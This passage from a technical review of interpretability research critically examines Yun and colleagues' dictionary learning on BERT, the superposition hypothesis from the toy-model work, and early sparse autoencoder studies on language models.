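Yun and colleagues do not state how many atoms they learned. In describing the general method, they write that "typically m > d", where m is the number of atoms and d the number of dimensions, "so that the representation is overcomplete". The appendix on optimisation lists the batch size, penalty, number of steps and graphics card model, but not m.

The atom numbers in the paper don't settle the question. The highest is 386, so the dictionary had at least 387 atoms, counting from zero. If Yun and colleagues had picked their examples evenly from more than 768 atoms, about half of the 26 atoms they describe would have numbers above 384, but only one does. The dictionary may have been small, or they may have started browsing at the beginning, which seems likely because 12 of the 26 have numbers of 51 or lower.

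The best available clue to the dictionary's size is the interactive website that Yun and colleagues built to accompany the paper. Visitors select an atom by entering a number "from 0 to 531", so the site covers 532 atoms. If those are all the atoms, the dictionary was undercomplete, with about 0.7 atoms for each of BERT's 768 dimensions. But the site may leave out some atoms, such as those that were hardly ever active, or show a different dictionary from the one in the paper. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the site was last changed in November 2021, five months after the paper appeared at a workshop.

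The dictionary's size is therefore unconfirmed. The evidence favours 532 atoms over any particular larger number, and no published figure supports calling the dictionary overcomplete. The training code must set m, so checking it could settle the question, though its default might differ from the value used for the published results. credwood's description of the code doesn't mention the size.

An undercomplete dictionary can't show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Even an overcomplete one would have shown this only with evidence that most of its atoms were real features, and Yun and colleagues describe only 26.

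### Following an atom through the layers

Yun and colleagues computed an importance score to find out where in BERT an atom matters. For each atom and layer, they averaged the atom's weights over the 1,000 words where those weights were largest. Plotting this average against the layer gives a curve for each atom.

The curves had two main shapes. Some peaked in the early layers and slowly declined, while others rose slowly and peaked after layer 6. Yun and colleagues took the smoothness of the curves to mean that BERT keeps a feature after forming it, but with less weight as it adds other features. BERT's normalisation would produce that kind of decline.

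Each layer changes the vector only partly, so neighbouring layers are similar, which could produce smooth curves for any direction. To check this, Yun and colleagues computed the same score for the individual coordinates of the activation vector. Those curves showed no particular pattern, so the two shapes seem to reflect something about the atoms.

The score is limited because it averages only the top 1,000 words. An atom for a common property, such as the past tense, has far more than 1,000 strong examples, so its score reflects only the strongest. For an atom that represents something occurring only 200 times, the other 800 words don't fit and lower the average. The curve is therefore better for comparing one atom across layers than for comparing different atoms.

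Yun and colleagues sorted the atoms into three levels:

| Level | Where the curve peaks | What the atoms respond to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Early layers | One meaning of a word | "left" as a verb |
| Middle | After layer 6 | A pattern within a phrase or sentence | A measurement followed by its conversion in brackets |
| High | After layer 6 | A pattern across a long stretch of text | The opening of a biography |

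The middle and high levels have similar curves, so Yun and colleagues told them apart by reading the examples themselves.

### Low-level atoms and the word "left"

Yun and colleagues tested atom 30 most carefully. At layer 0 (the input embedding), the words with the largest weights on this atom include "left" in several senses, such as the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, the words with the largest weights are all "left" used as a verb.

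The input embedding doesn't distinguish between uses of "left". To measure how the distinction develops, Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus of American English, which labels each word's part of speech. They compared the weights of atom 30 on "left" as a verb with its weights on other uses of "left". The averages were the same at layer 0, differed at layer 2 and differed more at layer 4, where a single threshold separated the two groups almost completely.

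They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether "left" was a verb from that one number, and compared it with two programs that label parts of speech:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Logistic regression on atom 30, layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

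Precision is the share of predicted verbs that really were verbs, recall is the share of the real verbs that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

This is the strongest quantitative result in the paper. It covers the cases the atom misses as well as the ones it gets right, unlike a list of top examples. It is also an early example of predicting a label from a single atom, now a standard test for sparse autoencoders.

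Still, the result doesn't show that the atom beats fine-tuned BERT in general. The gap is 0.2 points, and Yun and colleagues don't report the number of sentences or whether they held any back for testing. The two taggers have to label every word, while the regression only had to handle "left". Yun and colleagues also didn't compare atom 30 with the best single coordinate of the activation vector or with a probe on all 768 coordinates, so the result doesn't show how much dictionary learning added.

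The test also measures part of speech, while Yun and colleagues describe the atom as the sense "leaving, exiting". The atom's top examples at layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son in his will and an author who left a story unfinished. Both use "left" as a verb, but neither means "exiting", so "the verb 'left'" would be a more accurate label.

Other low-level atoms fit their labels less well. Yun and colleagues describe atom 16 as "park" used as a personal name, but its examples include the band Linkin Park, the zoo in Central Park and visitors to a theme park. They describe atom 33 as "light" as a noun, but its examples include a light-brown Volkswagen. In the first version of the paper, they claimed that all the top words in their table of examples had a single sense. In the workshop version, they changed this to "nearly all" and noted the Volkswagen as a rare exception.

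Some atoms also respond to different words with related meanings, so the dictionary does more than sort the uses of each word. The examples for the noun "mind" include the phrase "a memory in your head", and an atom for vegetation responds to both "tree" and "plant".

### Patterns in sentences

For ten middle-level atoms, Yun and colleagues looked at the 200 words with the largest weights at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the pattern they had identified:

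| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement with its conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doing or making something again | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports seasons written as two years | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting someone's view, with name and job | 15.5% | 99% | 100% | 98.5% |
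| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Span of years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| American places written as city and state | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |

An atom can be active at a layer where it scores 0%. At layers 4 and 6, the conversion atom responded to numbers and brackets in general, such as those in journal references and film cast lists, and it responded specifically to conversions only in later layers. Yun and colleagues interpret this as BERT building the pattern out of simpler parts.

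The method makes high percentages like these easy to get. Yun and colleagues named each pattern after reading examples that activated the atom, then judged for themselves how many examples fitted the name. They didn't report how often the patterns occur in random text, which matters for a broad label such as "something unfortunate happened". They also didn't check how many conversions or unfortunate events failed to activate the corresponding atoms. They chose the ten atoms themselves and called them "typical".

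The paper's appendix lists 15 passages for the African-names atom at layer 10. Six of them mention the same man, Mwanga, and clearly come from the same article. The 200 top words may therefore come from far fewer than 200 independent passages.

The appendix also gives examples for atoms that the table omits, and some of their labels look wrong. Yun and colleagues label atom 99 "past tense", but in all 15 of its examples a critic, magazine, company or ratings board ranks, reviews or releases something, as when *Rolling Stone* ranks a song. An atom for the past tense should also respond to descriptions of battles and births, which are common in Wikipedia. Atom 99 probably represents something like "verbs for the reception and release of cultural works". The label for atom 152, "in some locations", fits an example about a bank with its headquarters in Mogadishu but not one about a racehorse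 that was fond of rabbits.

This kind of error is hard to avoid when a person reads a list of top examples and looks for what they have in common, because a label can be true of every example and still be much too broad, and the reader can't tell this from the list.

### Changing the sentence

Yun and colleagues tested one middle-level atom, number 35, by writing new sentences. Its top examples at layer 8 contained several adjectives in a row, so they called the pattern "consecutive adjective". They started from a review of an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", altered it in various ways and recorded the atom's weight on one word:

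| Sentence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Only "thrilling" left of the first four adjectives | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the first four adjectives replaced by a marker for an unknown word | 5.3 |
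| Unrelated sentence about a game with balloons | 0.0 |

They concluded that sentences closer to the pattern produce larger weights. The experiment was a good test of their label because it varied the input on purpose instead of relying on whatever the training text contains. The result arguably contradicted the label. If the atom detected runs of adjectives, the sentence with four neutral words should have scored higher than the one with only "thrilling" left, but it scored lower.

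Judging by the numbers, the atom also seems to respond to judgement, or to the style of reviews. Most of the examples that Yun and colleagues show for it are opinions of films, albums and television programmes, and the new sentence about a book is also a review. The neutral condition isn't perfect, since "rock" and "electronic" name musical genres and are hardly typical adjectives. A run of adjectives in a setting without opinions, such as "a long, narrow, unheated corridor", would have helped to separate the effect of adjectives from that of judgement or review style.

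### Patterns across long passages

High-level atoms respond to patterns that readers can't identify from a few neighbouring words, so Yun and colleagues used LIME to find which parts of a passage contributed to an atom's activation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in 2016 as a general method for explaining a model's output.

They made many copies of a passage, hid a random selection of words in each, and ran every copy through BERT to recompute the atom's weight. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the weight from which words were visible. If hiding "born" usually lowers the weight, "born" gets a large positive coefficient.

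The regression gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Resemblance is the cosine between a list of zeros and ones, with ones marking the visible words, and a list of all ones. If three quarters of the words are visible, the cosine is √0.75, or about 0.87. Yun and colleagues ran the procedure twice, the second time only on the words with the largest coefficients from the first. Some coefficients were negative, meaning that hiding the word increased the atom's weight, and Yun and colleagues found these hard to interpret.

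For atom 322, the important words were names, birth dates, family relations and occupations, which are typical of the opening of a biography. Two other atoms matched the topics of war and music production. Atom 297, the most abstract, responded to text that repeats itself. One of its passages names the song "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, and another uses nearly identical phrases to list the passengers who may use several airport lounges. Yun and colleagues suggested that BERT was detecting two or more almost identical vectors "without caring what they are".

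The evidence for this atom is mixed. Some passages in the appendix are obviously repetitive, such as a bibliography of a series of music books. In others, only a name or an abbreviation recurs, as it would in almost any article. Nobody tested the idea by adding repetition to a passage that had none, though this would have been simple with the method already used for adjectives.

### Interventions, reconstruction and blind scoring

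Yun and colleagues measured how changes to BERT's input affected the atoms' activations, but they did not test whether the atoms affected BERT's output. They could have removed atom 30 from the vector for "left" at layer 4, run the remaining layers, and checked whether BERT's predictions for a nearby hidden word were still consistent with "left" being a verb. Without such a test, an atom might match a pattern that BERT's later layers don't use. Zhang and colleagues had already added and subtracted atoms in 2019, but only in word vectors, with no network to run on the result.

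Yun and colleagues also don't measure how much of BERT's behaviour the dictionary preserves. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues had measured this for image classifiers by running the network on rebuilt activations. For BERT, the equivalent would be the loss in accuracy at filling in hidden words. Yun and colleagues don't report the reconstruction error or the average number of active atoms per token either, so a reader can't tell how sparse a typical code is or how much of the vector it explains.

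Nobody scored the atoms blind, as Faruqui and colleagues had done for sparse word vectors with the word-intrusion test. A similar test with passages instead of words would have shown whether other readers could see the patterns that Yun and colleagues saw. A control using a network with random weights would also have helped, because Heap and colleagues later found that atoms from such networks can look interpretable. This concern applies less to the "left" result, because the distinction was absent from the input and grew from layer to layer.

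To address the concern that they had picked only good examples, Yun and colleagues directed readers of the workshop version to their website, which shows the top 200 words for any atom at a chosen layer. Readers could look for failures themselves, which few papers of the time allowed. The website doesn't replace a score, because each visitor would have to judge hundreds of atoms alone.

credwood called the paper the most promising work so far in the young field of mechanistic interpretability, at a time when Anthropic had published results of this kind only for toy models. credwood adapted the code to work with GPT-style models, which predict the next word, but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for one.

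## The superposition hypothesis and what earlier theory already said

Yun and colleagues assumed that activation vectors are sparse sums of atoms, but they didn't explain why a network would arrange information this way. About eighteen months after the first version of their paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argued that a network with more useful features than neurons can do better by giving features overlapping directions and accepting some interference between them. Most of the ideas in this hypothesis were older, so its novelty has to be judged claim by claim.

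### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it's hard to check whether they outnumber its neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

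h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over the features, where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. Apart from the error term, h = Wx is the equation of sparse dictionary learning, with W as the dictionary, x as the sparse code and h as the data. The toy network learns the dictionary in training, while an interpretability researcher sees only h and has to infer W and x.

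In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance:

| Share of the time each feature is zero | Features stored | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | At right angles |
| 80% | 4 | Two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | 5 | A pentagon |

With dense data, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the others. The same network without the ReLU does this at every level of sparsity, because a linear network can do no better than principal component analysis.

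### From dropping a feature to sharing a dimension

The ReLU lets a network represent two features in one dimension, as long as only one is active at a time. Suppose the features have weights 1 and −1, with b = 0. If their values are 0.7 and 0, then h is 0.7, and the network computes 0.7 for the first feature and −0.7 for the second. The ReLU turns the −0.7 into zero, so the output is right. It is also right when only the second feature is active. But if the values are 0.7 and 0.4, h is 0.3 and the output is 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both.

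The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average for the other. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, which is 1 − S, and that the main feature has importance 1 and the extra one importance I, with I no greater than 1. A hand calculation, which keeps b = 0 for the shared dimension, gives these expected losses:

dropping the extra feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)

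storing both: (1 + I)p²/6

As the probability p that a feature is active falls, the loss from dropping one feature shrinks in proportion to p, but the loss from storing both shrinks in proportion to p², because it arises only when both are active. Storing both therefore gives a lower loss once p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), where I is the importance of the extra feature relative to the other. This threshold is 57% for two equally important features and 16% when the extra feature is a tenth as important.

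Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and checked it against trained networks, varying the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 100% to 1%. The networks stored only the main feature, only the extra feature, or both. The loss curves of these solutions cross, so the best solution can jump from one to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias b. He found that the best weights change smoothly in some places. When both features are important and often active, the network may also give them nearly equal weights, confusing the two. McGrath and researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI independently reproduced the paper's basic results.

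*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full representation, where it stores them all.

### Geometry and computation

The pentagon is one of several regular arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

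Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature with its own dimension scores 1 and a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

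The network used perpendicular directions for features that tended to occur together, when it had enough dimensions. If it could keep only one direction for two such features, it stored their principal component. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

Storing features and reading them back isn't a useful computation, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. ReLU neurons can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With that method, a layer of 40 neurons could handle 20 features. They gave it 100 features of steadily decreasing importance. When all the features were always active, each neuron served only one of them. When each feature was active with probability 10%, a few neurons served more than one, and at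 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

This experiment is more informative about polysemantic neurons than the storage model is, because the ReLU acts on the hidden layer. In the storage model, rotating the hidden space does not change the output, so the individual hidden coordinates mean nothing. Even so, Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

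### Two meanings of "superposition"

In the older sense, superposition just means addition. Klindt and colleagues quote Smolensky's formal definition from 1990, in which a representation is superpositional if the vector for several propositions that hold together is the sum of the vectors for each. Olshausen and Field used the term for images in 1996, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used it for the senses of a word in 2016. In *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), Cheung and colleagues used it for storing several complete networks in one set of weights.

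Elhage and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a network has superposition only if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and purple is their sum, (1, 1). Purple is a superposition in Smolensky's sense but not in the newer one, because the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping. Both meanings are still in use. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for this same purple example, and later for networks with more features than neurons.

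Yun and colleagues' paper is titled *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning: contextualized embedding as a linear superposition of transformer factors*. Here "linear superposition" has its older meaning, that an activation vector is a sum of atoms. The title is therefore a precedent for part of the hypothesis, but the shared word makes the overlap look larger than it is.

### The hypothesis, premise by premise

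The superposition hypothesis combines five claims: features are directions, there are more features than dimensions, sparsity makes this workable, training produces this arrangement, and the arrangement explains polysemantic neurons.

**Features are directions.** Smolensky's definition has the same form as this premise, since it assigns each proposition a vector and adds the vectors up, but he was defining a kind of representation and did not claim that trained networks use it. Goh's 2016 essay did make that claim about the hidden vectors of trained networks. Elhage and colleagues assumed the premise, citing as support the vector arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues had found in word embeddings in 2013.

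**There are more features than dimensions.** Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on local and distributed coding in the brain. Four neurons that are either on or off can represent 16 stimuli, made from four shapes and four colours, because they have 16 possible patterns. This is a weaker claim than superposition, since the code assumes one stimulus at a time, whereas an activation vector has to represent several features at once. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' dictionary of about 2,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word vectors is a much closer precedent, though it describes a table of fixed vectors rather than the activations of a running network.

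Sparsity makes it possible to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements, provided most of the numbers are zero. This is the central result of a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing. In the example of three atoms in a plane, sparsity picked out one code among many that fitted equally well. Elhage and colleagues cite Candès and Tao (2005) and Donoho (2006) on compressed sensing.

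Compressed sensing and the superposition hypothesis share the same mathematical claim, but compressed sensing uses stronger methods. These may run a long optimisation to recover the sparse list of values, while the toy network has one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. However, compressed sensing methods are usually given a suitable set of directions, which the toy network has to learn.

Elhage and colleagues used this relationship to limit how much superposition their model could have. If no decoder can recover the features from m numbers, the toy network can't either. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit on features per dimension is

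1 / (p ln(1/p))

This gives about 4 features per dimension if each feature is active 10% of the time, 22 at 1% and 145 at 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues presented their finding that training produces superposition as new, writing that they were "not aware of feature superposition having been unambiguously demonstrated" in neural networks before. The closest precedent is Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' experiment with artificial ambiguous words, which also had a known right answer and used text containing far more different words than the vectors had dimensions.

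But it tested a weaker claim. The vectors added up because the training text mixed the contexts of two words, and they would have done so even with dimensions to spare. The experiment didn't test whether a network with too few dimensions would learn to overlap its features and still recover them. The toy models tested this and showed how the result changes with sparsity and importance. The claim that this premise was new looks sound for small networks.

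The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated concepts. Researchers had noticed such neurons long before 2022. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites reports of them from 2016 onwards, as well as Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who found that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) credit the explanation to Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* (March 2020), which made the same claim. Olah co-wrote both papers. The 2022 paper added networks in which researchers could watch polysemantic neurons appear as the features became sparser.

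Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) across two neurons. The directions are at right angles and don't interfere, yet each neuron's value depends on both features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. Elhage and colleagues had also pointed out that a code can spread every feature over every neuron without superposition. A polysemantic neuron is consistent with the superposition hypothesis but isn't much evidence for it.

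The two closest predecessors in language research share the early premises more than the later ones:

| Premise | Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are directions | Yes, for senses of words | Yes, for words in context | Assumed |
| More features than dimensions | About 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions | Described as typical, but dictionary size unconfirmed | Shown in toy networks |
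| Sparsity makes this workable | Assumed, with at most five atoms per word | Assumed, through a sparsity penalty | Shown by varying sparsity |
| Training produces it | Derived and tested for sums of senses | Not tested | Shown in toy networks |
| Explains polysemantic neurons | No, explains ambiguous words | Not addressed | Shown in toy networks |

Yun and colleagues come closer than the 2016 paper in one respect, since they worked with the activations of a transformer.

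### The paper's account of its ancestry

Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and named earlier interpretability papers that had speculated about it, *Zoom In* and their own *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They also named compressed sensing and the study of distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. They described their main contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in artificial networks.

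The related work section of *Toy Models of Superposition* traced the idea of superposition to two separate origins, the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons that led to *Zoom In*, and Cheung and colleagues' work on storing several models in one. The paper also discussed at length how its toy model differs from compressed sensing, and acknowledged advice from Piotr Indyk and Alex Dimakis, who work on compressed sensing.

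The September 2022 paper omits the work on word vectors and on BERT. None of its 57 references is to Smolensky, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, Goh's 2016 essay, or Yun and colleagues. It does cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea that features of the natural world are sparse. It also cites Cheung and colleagues, whose co-authors Chen and Olshausen later worked on the BERT paper. Goh co-wrote *Zoom In* and gave feedback on the 2022 paper, so at least one person involved knew the 2016 essay well.

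The version on Anthropic's website gives a broader account, in which Elhage and colleagues write that earlier papers "considered" superposition and that assuming something like it had in some cases helped to find interpretable structure. This version probably cites both Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' paper and Goh's essay, since a reader's summary, *Notes from the original paper*, lists them among the earlier works on feature superposition.

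### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, because such a list might help to show that the model would never behave in certain harmful ways. Superposition stands in the way, and they proposed three approaches:

- **Train models without superposition.** In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations is enough, but the loss rises. They expected the cost to be large for language models, which have many rare features. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, might reduce it.
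- **Find the features afterwards.** One would take an ordinary trained model and search for an overcomplete set of directions that describes its activations.
- **Combine the two.** One could train a model with less superposition, or with a different architecture, so that the directions are easier to find.

Elhage and colleagues noted that searching for directions after training is dictionary learning. They called it a "relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and considered only its size new. For a large language model, the data might be a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many atoms as there are neurons. They also expected it to be hard to know how many features to look for. They didn't mention that Yun and colleagues had already tried the approach on a transformer, on a far smaller scale.

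### Superposition and sparse coding in recent theory

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi and colleagues later made the connection more exact. They write that sparse coding and compressed sensing study the same question as superposition, which is when a sparse list of numbers can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. They stress that the answer depends on the decoder. For two features in one dimension, as in the example above, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both features as they become rare, while the best linear decoder never recovers more than half.

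Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many active features the toy model's single ReLU step can identify when each feature is either on or off. With d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, it can identify almost every combination of up to about d/log n active features. If it must identify every combination, the limit falls to about √d.

For 512 neurons and 131,072 features, these limits are about 43 and 23, ignoring constant factors. Both are far below the 256 active atoms that the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes can allow in 512 dimensions.

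Klindt and colleagues address the premise that features are directions. They argue that if a network's training task depends on all the hidden variables behind its data, and the network loses none of them, then its activations are a linear function of those variables. If the variables are also sparse, compressed sensing gives the conditions under which sparse coding can recover them. They also tested whether vectors add in a vision transformer. For example, the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was statistically significant for the network's vectors but not for the raw pixels.

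These results describe what follows if a network has sparse linear features, but measuring whether a real network has more of them than dimensions is harder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes calculating an effective number of features from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations. If this number exceeds the layer's dimension, the layer has superposition. The measure depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, so it can't show whether they are real.

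In the toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed. This predicts that training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested the prediction and reports that such training does reduce superposition when the task is hard for the network's size, but that networks with capacity to spare can gain features instead.

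*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes AI safety researchers as having "imported" compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics while exploring superposition. The methods did come from there, but both Goh and Yun et al. had already applied dictionary learning to trained networks. The toy models gave researchers a reason to expect that an overcomplete dictionary would find real features.

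Anthropic's researchers later treated that expectation as unproven. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their interpretability work, they left open whether there is evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis", the idea that a network has a definite set of true features, or whether features are only a useful abstraction.

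## What the sparse autoencoder papers of 2022 to 2024 demonstrated

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tried what Elhage and colleagues had suggested three months earlier, which was to search a trained model for an overcomplete set of directions. They wanted to know whether a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty finds the directions that produced its data or other directions that reconstruct the data just as well.

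### Recovering known features

Sharkey and his co-authors began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data vector a weighted sum of a few of them. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as one would expect of real features. They scored a dictionary by finding each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any atom, then averaging these values.

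The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly when the penalty strength was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, it reconstructed the vectors well but found the wrong directions, and with a stronger one, hardly any atoms were active. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many atoms as there were true directions also did well, so one didn't need to know the right number in advance.

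Olshausen and Field recovered known parts from artificial images in 1996, using iterative inference. Sharkey and his co-authors were surprised that a one-pass encoder could do the same. They noted that Wright and Ma had proved a related result about L1 minimisation, and that Whittington and colleagues had independently shown in 2022 that autoencoders recover true features under certain conditions.

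They then turned to the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia. The true features were unknown, so they relied on signs that had pointed to the right settings in the artificial data. For example, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same atoms, because they are unlikely to agree unless they have found the true features. A dictionary larger than necessary should also contain atoms that never activate.

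Neither sign appeared clearly. Dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed, and even the largest had no dead atoms. Sharkey and his co-authors took the absence of dead atoms as very weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream represented more than 100,000 features. They warned that extracting that many features from a large model might cost more than training it. In a later comment, Sharkey wrote that the autoencoders were probably undertrained, and that he regretted publishing the figure because many people read too much into it.

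Other researchers repeated both experiments over the following months, using an even smaller transformer with 128 neurons per MLP layer, and posted their results online. They found that some atoms were nearly identical in dictionaries of different sizes, while the rest matched no better than random directions would. This split was not visible in the average similarity between dictionaries. They also traced a puzzling pattern in the original plots to the loss formula, which divided the penalty by the number of atoms and so weakened it for large dictionaries. The passages that most activated the atoms often had clear themes, but nobody had yet compared them with the passages that most activated neurons.

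### Readability scores against baselines

In September 2023 several of these researchers, with Sharkey as supervisor, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham and colleagues used the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained their autoencoders mainly on the residual stream, one layer at a time, using 5 million to 50 million activation vectors. A run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

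They scored readability with a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced for neurons earlier that year. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate an atom and writes a description. GPT-3.5 then uses only the description to predict how active the atom will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

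Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 atoms per layer and did the same for the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. In the early layers their atoms scored far higher than all of these, but the lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 the atoms scored about as well as independent components, and in the last layer they scored barely better than the baselines. Features in later layers may be harder to describe from the text that activates them because they often serve to influence the next token.

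The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five atoms in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The atom that scored 0.55 responds to the letter W and words beginning with it.

Dictionaries with half as many atoms as dimensions were about as readable as those with several times as many. The readability scores support sparse dictionary learning as a way to find readable directions, but they don't show that the model has more features than dimensions. Larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity increased, with no bend in the curve, and took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

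### Changing an answer with few atoms

They also tested whether the atoms affect what the model does. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should predict "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on this kind of sentence and on a version with a different name in place of Bob. They recorded the sparse codes for both, then edited the residual stream for the original sentence:

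x′ = x + Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weight of atom j in the original sentence, z̄ⱼ is its weight in the other sentence, dⱼ is the atom, and the sum covers only the atoms chosen for editing. If those atoms carry the information about the name, the model should predict the new name. Cunningham and colleagues ordered the atoms so that each additional edit brought the model's predictions as close as possible to those for the other sentence.

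In layer 11 of the larger model, this took fewer and smaller edits with sparse atoms than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity mattered. The comparison left out independent components, although they had been the strongest alternative on readability.

Removing a single atom also had effects that made sense given what the atom responded to. One atom responded mostly to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, as in "let's". Other atoms responded to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "don't" and "I'll".

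The dictionaries still lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to going from 25 equally likely choices for the next token to 40. The method also worked badly on MLP neurons, where in many layers so many atoms died that the remaining ones were no longer overcomplete.

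### A one-layer model in detail

Bricken and colleagues published their study a few weeks later, in October 2023. They had first tried training a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons remained polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even though only one neuron is ever active.

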